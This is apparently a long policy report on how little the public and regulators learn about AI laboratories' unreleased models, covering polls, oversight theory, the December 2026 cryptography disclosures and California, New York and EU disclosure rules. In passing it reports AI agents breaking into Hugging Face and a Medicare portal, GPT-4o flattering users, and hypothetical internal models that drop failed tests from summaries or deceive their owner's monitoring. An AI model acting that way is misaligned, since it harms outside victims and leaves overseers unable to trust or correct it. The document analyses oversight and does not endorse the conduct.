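4. They measured visits to the articles and the number of posts on Twitter, both about the specific subject and about the wider policy area.

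The articles led to 13,166 extra posts about the policy area over the week, equal to about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. The figures imply about 21,000 posts on a normal day, so discussion rose by an average of about 9% per day over the week. That is still a large effect for a few mostly small outlets, and it was similar in different parts of the population.

The experiment is good evidence that more stories about data centres or unreleased models would make people discuss those subjects more, but much weaker evidence that the stories would make people better informed. King and colleagues counted posts, and someone can post about a subject without having learned anything about it. They also followed the effect for a week, while beliefs about AI have built up over years. A few extra articles might also make less difference when a subject is already in the news every day.

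The experiment also can't show that chatbot stories give people a false picture of AI. To test that, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read several weeks of AI news with or without stories about unreleased models, then ask them what the laboratories have built. If the two groups gave similar answers, the lack of such stories in the news would be a poor explanation for the public's mistakes. The volunteers would pay more attention than ordinary readers, so a difference between the groups would show only what coverage could teach people who read it.

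### Caution without technical knowledge

People can have a sensible opinion about how fast a technology should develop without knowing how it works. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow. Between 61% and 65% of every age group thought it was advancing too quickly, although people under 30 were far more likely than those over 65 to have heard a lot about AI (61% against 36%). Women had heard less about AI than men but were more likely to think the pace was too fast (68% against 58%).

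The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question between 24 and 28 September. The poll came just after a month of headlines about uncontrolled agents and a resignation at Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

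The Pew and AP-NORC polls can't establish whether September's news changed public opinion. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly" in Pew's survey and about 66% in AP-NORC's. The wording and the panels also differed.

The public supports caution about AI but also expects some benefits from it. In a May 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of respondents expected AI to help medical research, but only 19% expected it to help the economy and 14% expected it to help with household utility costs. People in both parties wanted more regulation. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten people, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.

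Knowledge still seems to affect what people worry about and whom they trust. The table gives some of Bryson Gillette's results by test score. "Expert-level" AI matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI far exceeds the best people at almost every mental task.

| | Low score | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 48% | 65% | 79% |
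| Solving major scientific problems is a good reason to develop it | 59% | 67% | 69% |
| Something will prevent expert-level AI from being developed | 26% | 16% | 8% |

Even among low scorers, 70% were concerned about AI's long-term effects, which supports the view that people can be cautious without knowing much. But low scorers' first choice was for technology companies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development than the public as a whole, so self-rated knowledge and test scores were associated with quite different opinions.

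The scores may exaggerate the effect of knowledge. If most of the 16 items described things AI could already do, people who tend to believe AI can do anything would have scored well without knowing much, and would also have found warnings about extinction easier to believe. More educated people also scored higher, and their education may have influenced their views in other ways.

Respondents may also have meant different things by "too quickly". One may have been thinking of homework and another of jobs or a data centre down the road, and neither answer depends on how fast the laboratories' internal models are improving. METR did not publish its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed until 5 November, after both polls, so respondents could not have known how much AI progress had sped up, though they could reasonably have wanted it to slow down.

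Pew's survey also found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. About 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly, the same as in 2024.

The change in confidence in government probably has more to do with party politics than with AI. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Republicans without confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats without confidence rose 20 points to 74%. Neither party had an advantage on AI in September 2026, when 23% of adults told AP-NORC they trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

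## How democratic oversight depends on what the public can see

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but that opinion doesn't affect any particular decision inside a laboratory. Four things have to happen before the public can hold a company to account for such a decision:

1. Someone outside the company learns of it.
2. Enough people care about it to give officials a reason to respond.
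3. An institution has the power to investigate the decision or change it.
4. The institution uses that power.

A failure at any step stops the process. The public could not object to what OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki until outside researchers found it. People may hear about a decision and not mind it, or worry about AI in general without caring about that decision. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar did care about incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI refused to answer their questions. Both are Democrats, and in 2026 Republicans controlled the House committees that could have issued a subpoena. State legislators had the power to ban secrecy agreements for data centres, yet by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a ban.

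If each p is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have, the chance that all four succeed is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose outsiders learn of only 10% of the decisions that deserve attention, and each of the three later steps succeeds 80% of the time. The public then holds companies to account for about 5% of those decisions. If people were certain to care, the share would rise only to 6%, whereas if outsiders learned of half the decisions, it would rise to 26%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better laws or a more concerned public may achieve little if almost nobody outside the company knows what it is doing.

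Officials can sometimes skip the first two steps. For example, an inspector with the right to enter a laboratory might find a problem that no outsider knew about.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. They read documents, commission studies and hold hearings, partly to deter misconduct. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

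Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators had good reasons to prefer "fire alarms", where Congress responds to complaints from citizens and interest groups, to "police patrols", where Congress looks for problems itself. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that harmed nobody, and it misses many harmful ones because it looks only at a sample. With fire alarms, the people harmed do most of the searching, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

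Congress doesn't rely on alarms alone. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Alarms also don't guarantee a response. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that political scientists knew far less about why individual legislators step in than about the procedures that alert them. They emphasise the role of lobbyists, who give sympathetic legislators the information and staff work they need to intervene. If they are right, a complaint from a well-organised industry is more likely to get a response than an equally serious one from people without lobbyists.

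The fire-alarm theory of oversight is about government agencies, which have to publish their rules and answer many requests for records. Private companies have no such general duty. Fire alarms also work best when people know that someone has harmed them and who did it. A person who loses a disability benefit knows this, but someone who faces a slightly higher risk because of a model inside a laboratory does not know about the risk or who created it.

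### A faulty chatbot and a faulty research system

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why people outside a company seldom raise concerns about its unreleased models. Once a company sells a model, users report faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Regulators can learn from this without the company's help. According to Kwon and Casper, internal deployment produces no such signals, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them.

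On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had begun to flatter them and praise obviously bad ideas, and posted examples online. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later admitted that its tests had missed the problem, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Suppose an internal model summarises safety tests for the researchers building its successor, and it sometimes leaves out a failed test. The researchers have thousands of results to get through, so they read only the summaries. Customers might encounter the consequences in the successor months later, but they could not trace them to the earlier model. Kwon and Casper stress that decisions about internal models help determine what the public gets later, and how soon.

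| | Faulty chatbot | Faulty internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Who might notice | Hundreds of millions of users | The employees who work with it |
| Who can test it | Any researcher with an account | Staff, and evaluators the company lets in |
| What pushes the company to fix it | Complaints, bad publicity, lost customers | Worse research, if staff find the cause |
| What a regulator can see without asking | Public complaints and published tests | Usually nothing |

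A fault in a model is more likely to be reported when more people use it. Suppose that one user in 100,000 notices a fault and reports it. With 100 million users, the company gets about 1,000 reports. If only 3,000 employees use the model, the chance of even one report is about 3%. But employees know much more about the models and watch them more closely. If one in 1,000 would notice and report the fault, the chance of at least one report rises to 95%. The company may therefore be likely to find the fault, but the report goes to a manager, and nobody outside hears of it unless the company or an employee passes it on.

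Regulators can't easily make up for gaps in public information by demanding documents. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may need to know a model's abilities or training compute to establish that the law covers it, but may have no right to demand that information until this is established. Even a broad right to request records is little help if officials don't know that a model exists. By contrast, nuclear inspectors in the United States are stationed at the plants, and drug companies must send regulators their plans for human trials before the trials begin.

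### What 2026 revealed about the argument

Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment produces no outside signals described the situation in January 2026, before the year's main incidents, and now looks too strong. OpenAI's agents left thousands of edits on a public wiki, and Hugging Face, an outside victim, could examine its own computers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), such breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. OpenAI wrote in a late August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

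In each of these cases, however, the agents had reached someone else's computer, and even then the owner may not notice. Australia's security agencies missed the breach of the Medicare portal. A model that designs experiments on its owner's computers would leave even less for outsiders to find. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that outsiders can learn about an internal model if it damages something of theirs or if insiders talk, but will seldom hear about faults in everyday research.

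Kwon and Casper may also overestimate how much the public can learn from released products. Users report what annoys them, and people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may not notice that an answer is wrong. Very few users would discover by accident that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so specialists have to look for such abilities. If a single misuse could kill many people, a complaint after release would come too late to prevent the harm.

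The gap between three days for GPT-4o's flattery and 97 for the Medicare breach is large, but the faults were very different, and two cases can't establish a rule. A better test would collect faults that companies eventually disclosed, in both released and internal models, and compare how long each stayed secret. It would still miss faults that nobody ever disclosed, most of which are probably in internal models.

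### Informed regulators or an informed public

Oversight may not require ordinary people to know much about AI. American bank supervisors give each bank a confidential rating, and customers can safely keep money in a bank without seeing its rating. Regulators can likewise examine an AI lab's trade secrets without revealing them to its rivals. They can also hire people who understand the lab's tests, while most of the public doesn't have the time or training to read a system card.

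But specialists may come to serve the industry they supervise, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation designed mainly for their benefit. The risk is considerable in AI because few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the laboratories or might want to. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of its team during the assessment, but a less careful body might not have done so.

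Even regulators who have not been captured may put less effort into good regulation than they should, a problem Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson discuss as slack. They note that one possible remedy is to have another body oversee the agency, but legislators who do so usually know less than the experts they supervise. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight can prevent this. The success of oversight presumably depends largely on whether legislators can check what officials tell them and punish lies, both of which are harder when the evidence is secret.

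The history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American communications and breaks foreign ones, supports both sides. In the 1970s the agency helped revise the country's encryption standard without explaining the changes, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a powerful method of attack, which the standard resisted unusually well. One of the standard's designers at IBM later confirmed that the team had known of the method in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

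The NSA later promoted a method of generating random numbers, which US officials adopted as part of a standard in 2006. Two Microsoft researchers showed the next year that its designers could have built in a back door, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had done so. The government withdrew the method in 2014. At the time, the public could not tell whether the agency's secrecy was strengthening everyone's encryption, as it had in the earlier case, or weakening it, as it probably did in this one. The public learned of the probable back door because independent experts were able to examine the design.

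A well-informed public gives elected officials a reason to act. Legislators decide how much money and power a regulator gets, and they have little to gain from giving it either to address a problem voters have never heard of. Voters also have a right to a say in which risks companies may impose on them, and expertise in AI doesn't settle that question.

Public alarm can also lead to bad laws. People complain about what they can see, so legislators may write detailed rules about data centres' water use but none about research inside the laboratories. A frightening story may lead legislators to ban something harmless. Interest groups can raise false alarms on purpose, for example to get the government to investigate a competitor.

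Regulators need the test results, logs and methods, while the public mainly needs to know that a capability exists, who is examining it, and what they concluded. This is enough for voters to press for action, though they still depend on independent experts to notice when a regulator is wrong.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Secrecy is sometimes plainly justified. On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the new US standards for post-quantum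 cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

The public had been getting the story in pieces all week. On 30 November, Anthropic published its unrelated papers on lattice cryptography. Their most worrying result was a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods. Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) wrote that using the attack against today's systems would take quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions". The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (*Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026) observed that the attack nevertheless produced some scary headlines.

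Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies revealed that American AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions.

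A weakness that only a well-equipped foreign intelligence service could use might endanger military secrets without putting anyone's bank account at risk. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said much the same on 3 December. He called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His agency had heard of it from the United States through classified channels. When reporters asked who had made the discovery, he told them to ask the NSA.

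For a few days, people could read almost nothing about the attack that worried the government, although they could read a great deal about another that posed little danger. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, which protects much online banking. The Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a widely used version, was still unbroken.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The Times relied on people familiar with the matter, who said the request was weeks old (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied it. On 8 December the NSA still would not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026,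 *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), but it insisted that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if it had asked for the pause, because cryptography is a small part of what the laboratories do.

Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed closer cooperation between the laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. Goldwasser accepted that a dangerous discovery may have to stay secret while people assess it and prepare a defence, but opposed slowing the research. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which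 would benefit from a thriving market for cryptography. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, and most cryptographers have long believed in open testing.

A pause could still help by limiting the number of people who know how the attacks work, and it might prevent a second discovery before anyone has dealt with the first. It could not remove existing weaknesses or stop a foreign laboratory from finding them. In their statement, the companies cited Goldwasser's warning that slowing research won't stop adversaries, which suggests that they did not want a long pause.

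The case for secrecy depends on what the companies are keeping secret:

- **The method.** Publishing it would help attackers at once. A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw within weeks, but replacing cryptography takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027.

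- **The affected algorithms.** Naming them would tell defenders which systems to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look. Reasonable people could disagree about this, and the answer may change as more organisations switch.

- **The existence of the capability.** Even this gives something away, because rivals will search harder once they know there is something to find. But secrecy also has a cost. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, so people who don't know about a weakness may go on sending secrets that will eventually become readable.

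- **The date of the discovery.** A date would probably be of little use to an attacker. Outsiders do need it to check the companies' claim that they told the government "promptly", and to judge how long officials waited before warning everyone else. The companies withheld their exact timelines anyway.

Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview on a proposed digital-signature scheme and a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems then in use. The difference suggests that Anthropic was secretive in December partly because of the danger, and not simply out of habit.

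In *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026), Reviery complains that the December statement "answers who and says almost nothing about what". The companies probably couldn't have safely published much more about the weaknesses themselves, but they could have said more about how officials were handling them. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when" but did not mention Congress, so readers can't tell whether any elected representative outside the administration knew.

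VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". Secret supervision can still be accountable. After The New York Times exposed illegal CIA spying on Americans in December 1974, Congress investigated and set up permanent committees that can routinely examine classified work. Those committees could ask the NSA what it requested from the laboratories, and tell the public whether they were satisfied without revealing the weaknesses.

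### What public attention produced in 2026

By the November midterm elections, AI had become prominent in American politics. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. People can encounter all of these in their own lives. Unreleased models had been in the news for months, but a candidate would have found it harder to explain how those models affected voters.

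AI probably changed few election results. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the data-centre ballots. That is plausible because the two parties raised similar worries, and neither had an advantage on the issue in September's AP-NORC poll. Voters who cared about AI often had no obvious reason to prefer one party's candidate.

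The elections may affect oversight anyway. Democrats, the party of Ryan and Casar, won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. They could then use subpoenas to compel OpenAI to answer the sort of question it refused to answer in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer noted that campaign groups backed by the AI industry had done poorly while groups that favour AI safety had done well, and thought strong legislation had become much more likely. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

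The most ambitious proposal so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill appeared in a month with many alarming stories about AI agents, though its sponsors may well have started work on it earlier.

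The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. This is a serious problem if the list of precursor traits is as broad as Reason believes, because the law would take away familiar products to prevent something that may not exist yet. But the sponsors can't just drop the list, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone might not apply until a laboratory had already built it.

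In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. Such a law would apply to work that happens almost entirely inside the laboratories, where no customer or neighbour could report a violation. Officials enforcing the ban would need at least as much access to every leading laboratory as METR had during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and they would have to keep going back.

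## What disclosure laws require about unreleased systems

California, New York and the European Union have rules that apply to models a company uses only internally. These rules mostly rely on the company to describe its own models, and the public sees little of what it writes. No current law gives officials as much access to an AI laboratory as METR had at Anthropic.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These duties apply even if the company never releases the model.

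The company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from the internal use of its models. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework describes procedures, not particular models. The company must also publish a report on each new model it deploys. The Act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays internal doesn't need a report.

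Only the state's Office of Emergency Services regularly receives information about internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use.

A company must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident covers a catastrophe, a death or injury after someone steals a model or the company loses control of it, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the Act did not apply to the hacking by OpenAI's agents. Pho also reports that Scott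 Wiener, the senator who wrote the Act, called this a mistake.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators lowered it to address opponents' concerns. They also replaced a requirement for companies to publish their internal-use risk assessments with the confidential summaries.

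### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", the law firm DWT reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

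The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds, framework and quarterly summaries as SB 53, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also gives officials somewhat more control. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different reporting schedule. Before working on a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement identifying itself and its main owners, and the office will publish a list of filers. The penalty for each repeat violation can be up to $3 million.

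The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also lets the office share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, such as the attorney general. California's matching clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, so it is unclear whether officials there could share a summary with the legislature.

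Both states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws. But New York's office may consider further publication requirements, so it might be able to require companies to publish information about their internal models without a new law.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

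It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that a company never sells. Kwon and Casper think the rules probably do in most cases. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU "for own use". One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that helps develop commercial products.

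Under the Code, the company gives regulators a general description of how it manages risk. It must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, within two to 15 days depending on severity. It must provide a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators will usually not receive this report for an internal model. This conclusion is in some tension with their reading of the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. The Commission or a court will have to settle the question.

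A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. The notice could alert officials before anyone uses the model, but only if the Act covers it. The public would still see little, because the Code asks companies to publish summaries only when doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing models, and regulators who can't find out for themselves which models exist.

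| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must the company assess or report again? | What can regulators find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, with a narrow research exemption | When it judges that abilities have changed materially | General procedures and serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Every three months, and when its own criteria require it | Summaries without test data |
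| RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | The same, plus a list of companies but not of their models |
| AIREA (proposed) | Its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release outside the company | No rule suited to gradual changes | Code, data and model weights, if officials know whom to ask |

The state laws require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but do not define "extensively". The duty to send summaries does not depend on that word, because it covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A larger weakness than the undefined term is that a company that seldom assesses a model will have little to summarise. The attorney general could act if the company had broken its framework, which the company writes itself.

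Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to more tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to require a new disclosure under the company's criteria, but by March the model may be able to do much more. The next summary might not mention this, and officials have no independent way to check.

One proposed remedy is to base legal duties on what a model does. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or lets it use sensitive systems, even if the company calls this research. Officials would still need the company to tell them what the model does. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

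### One model under three laws

Suppose the laws stay as they are, and a Californian company lets its staff use a new model from 1 February to 31 May 2027, then retires it without releasing it. The model is above all the thresholds, and some of the staff using it work in New York and Paris. The company assesses the risk before the staff start using the model, and sends its summaries at the end of March and June.

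| Law | What an official learns | What a citizen learns |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of the risk assessment on 31 March, and perhaps an update on 30 June | The company's general framework, with nothing about this model |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus the company's identity from its earlier filing | The framework, the company's name on a public list, and possibly something in the office's first annual report in January 2028 |
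| EU AI Act and Code | Possibly a notice during training, and the company's general procedures | Probably nothing about this model |

The first summary arrives two months after staff started using the model, and the second a month after they stopped. Staff use the model for longer than the three months between filings, so at least one filing date must fall during that time. If the company had chosen to report to California every six months, staff could have started and stopped using the model between two summaries. Neither state requires the summary to name the model or give its test scores, so an official might not realise the model was new.

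Suppose the model breaks into another company's server in April and copies some files, and the model's owner discovers this on 1 May. If nobody is hurt and the damage is small, neither New York's nor California's law is likely to require a report. If the model had also deceived its owner's monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, the owner would have to report it to New York by 4 May and to California by 16 May. The EU's deadline would fall between 3 and 16 May if the event counted as a serious incident. Californians might read about it in the state's annual report in January 2028, eight months after the discovery, but that report combines incidents and omits companies' names.

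These deadlines are shorter than the roughly one month OpenAI took in 2026 to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach after recording it internally. If the breach had met the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. But the report would have gone to an American state, and neither law would have required anyone to pass it on to Australia.

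### What a confidential summary can't do for voters

A confidential summary may help an agency, because its staff can compare it with earlier ones, ask the company questions, and prepare for an emergency. But SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, so the office could lawfully refuse a reporter who asked for a summary. If a summary revealed a serious danger and the office did nothing, voters would have no reason to complain, because they wouldn't know about the danger or the inaction.

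SB 53 requires the office to review companies' incident reports but not the summaries, and the office's annual report covers only incidents. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weak one for withholding every summary indefinitely.

No public evidence yet shows that the summaries have been useful. California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none so far. In Europe, OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, but the public can't tell whether it arrived early enough to be useful. Without revealing secrets, agencies could publish how many summaries they received, how often they asked for more information, and whether any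 company changed its plans as a result.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that the state should begin by gathering evidence, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, while waiting too long may leave people unprotected. They also want California to get better at checking companies' claims and to ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. Their case is reasonable, but the public can't use confidential evidence when debating the next law.

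### A fuller list of disclosures

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that companies should answer about models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, or maintaining the company's core computer systems. The questions would apply even if customers also use the model, so a company couldn't avoid them by releasing it.

| Category | What companies would disclose | Main costs | Remedies |
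|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones, scores on AI research tests, and the share of computing they use | Reveals strategy, and may push rivals to speed up | Tell regulators first, publish later, and use rounded or general figures |
| Usage | The tasks, how long models work without human direction, and how much of their work experts review | Reveals methods and may bring bad publicity | Publish a broad description and give details to trusted outsiders |
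| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and results of tests for misalignment | Could help attackers, or the models themselves, to avoid the safeguards | Redact public versions and send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to problems | Exposes weak procedures, so companies may avoid looking for them | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

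If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four questions: what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how far its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how many of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The public would learn the most about the capability gap from the second answer. A company could say that its internal model was far better at hacking than any model on sale without explaining how it had made the model.

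Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. For the imaginary model above, a public report would be due by 2 May 2027, and probably sooner. Charnock and colleagues also discuss Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that a company update its report when something undermines its previous argument that the model is safe. The update could be shorter if the model's abilities or risks had grown less.

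Reporting would cost the most at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Charnock and colleagues, who have not measured the cost, expect later reports to be fairly cheap because companies could reuse test results and the summaries they already write for the states.

They admit that the reports would be hard for outsiders to verify, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later compare the reports with what came out. This seems optimistic, because a written record helps only if the truth eventually comes out, and it may not for a model the company never releases. A report can also be accurate and still leave out something important, as the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did.

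### Security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A description of a monitoring system could help someone defeat it, and a rival could use the date of a training run to estimate when a new product will appear. Giving the information to a government agency doesn't remove the danger, since spies or thieves might break into the agency's files. Reports from several laboratories together would be especially valuable to them.

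Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in other industries already manage this, though it requires secure facilities and expert staff. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security when it publishes its framework or a report on a released model. The company must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The legislature could apply the same rule to public versions of internal-use summaries.

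Even a heavily redacted summary might reveal that a powerful new model exists, and a rival might respond by speeding up its own work. Delaying the report by a few months would reduce this risk but make the report less useful to voters while the company was still using the model. One compromise would be to publish a short statement about risks and safeguards immediately and the details later.

### Whistleblowers and independent auditors

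Employees can reveal what a report leaves out, but SB 53 protects fewer of them than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that removed contractors from the bill and limited its special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but a frightening internal experiment may not break any law.

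The Act protects the people it covers when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to address the problem. If they show in court that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what they have done about each report.

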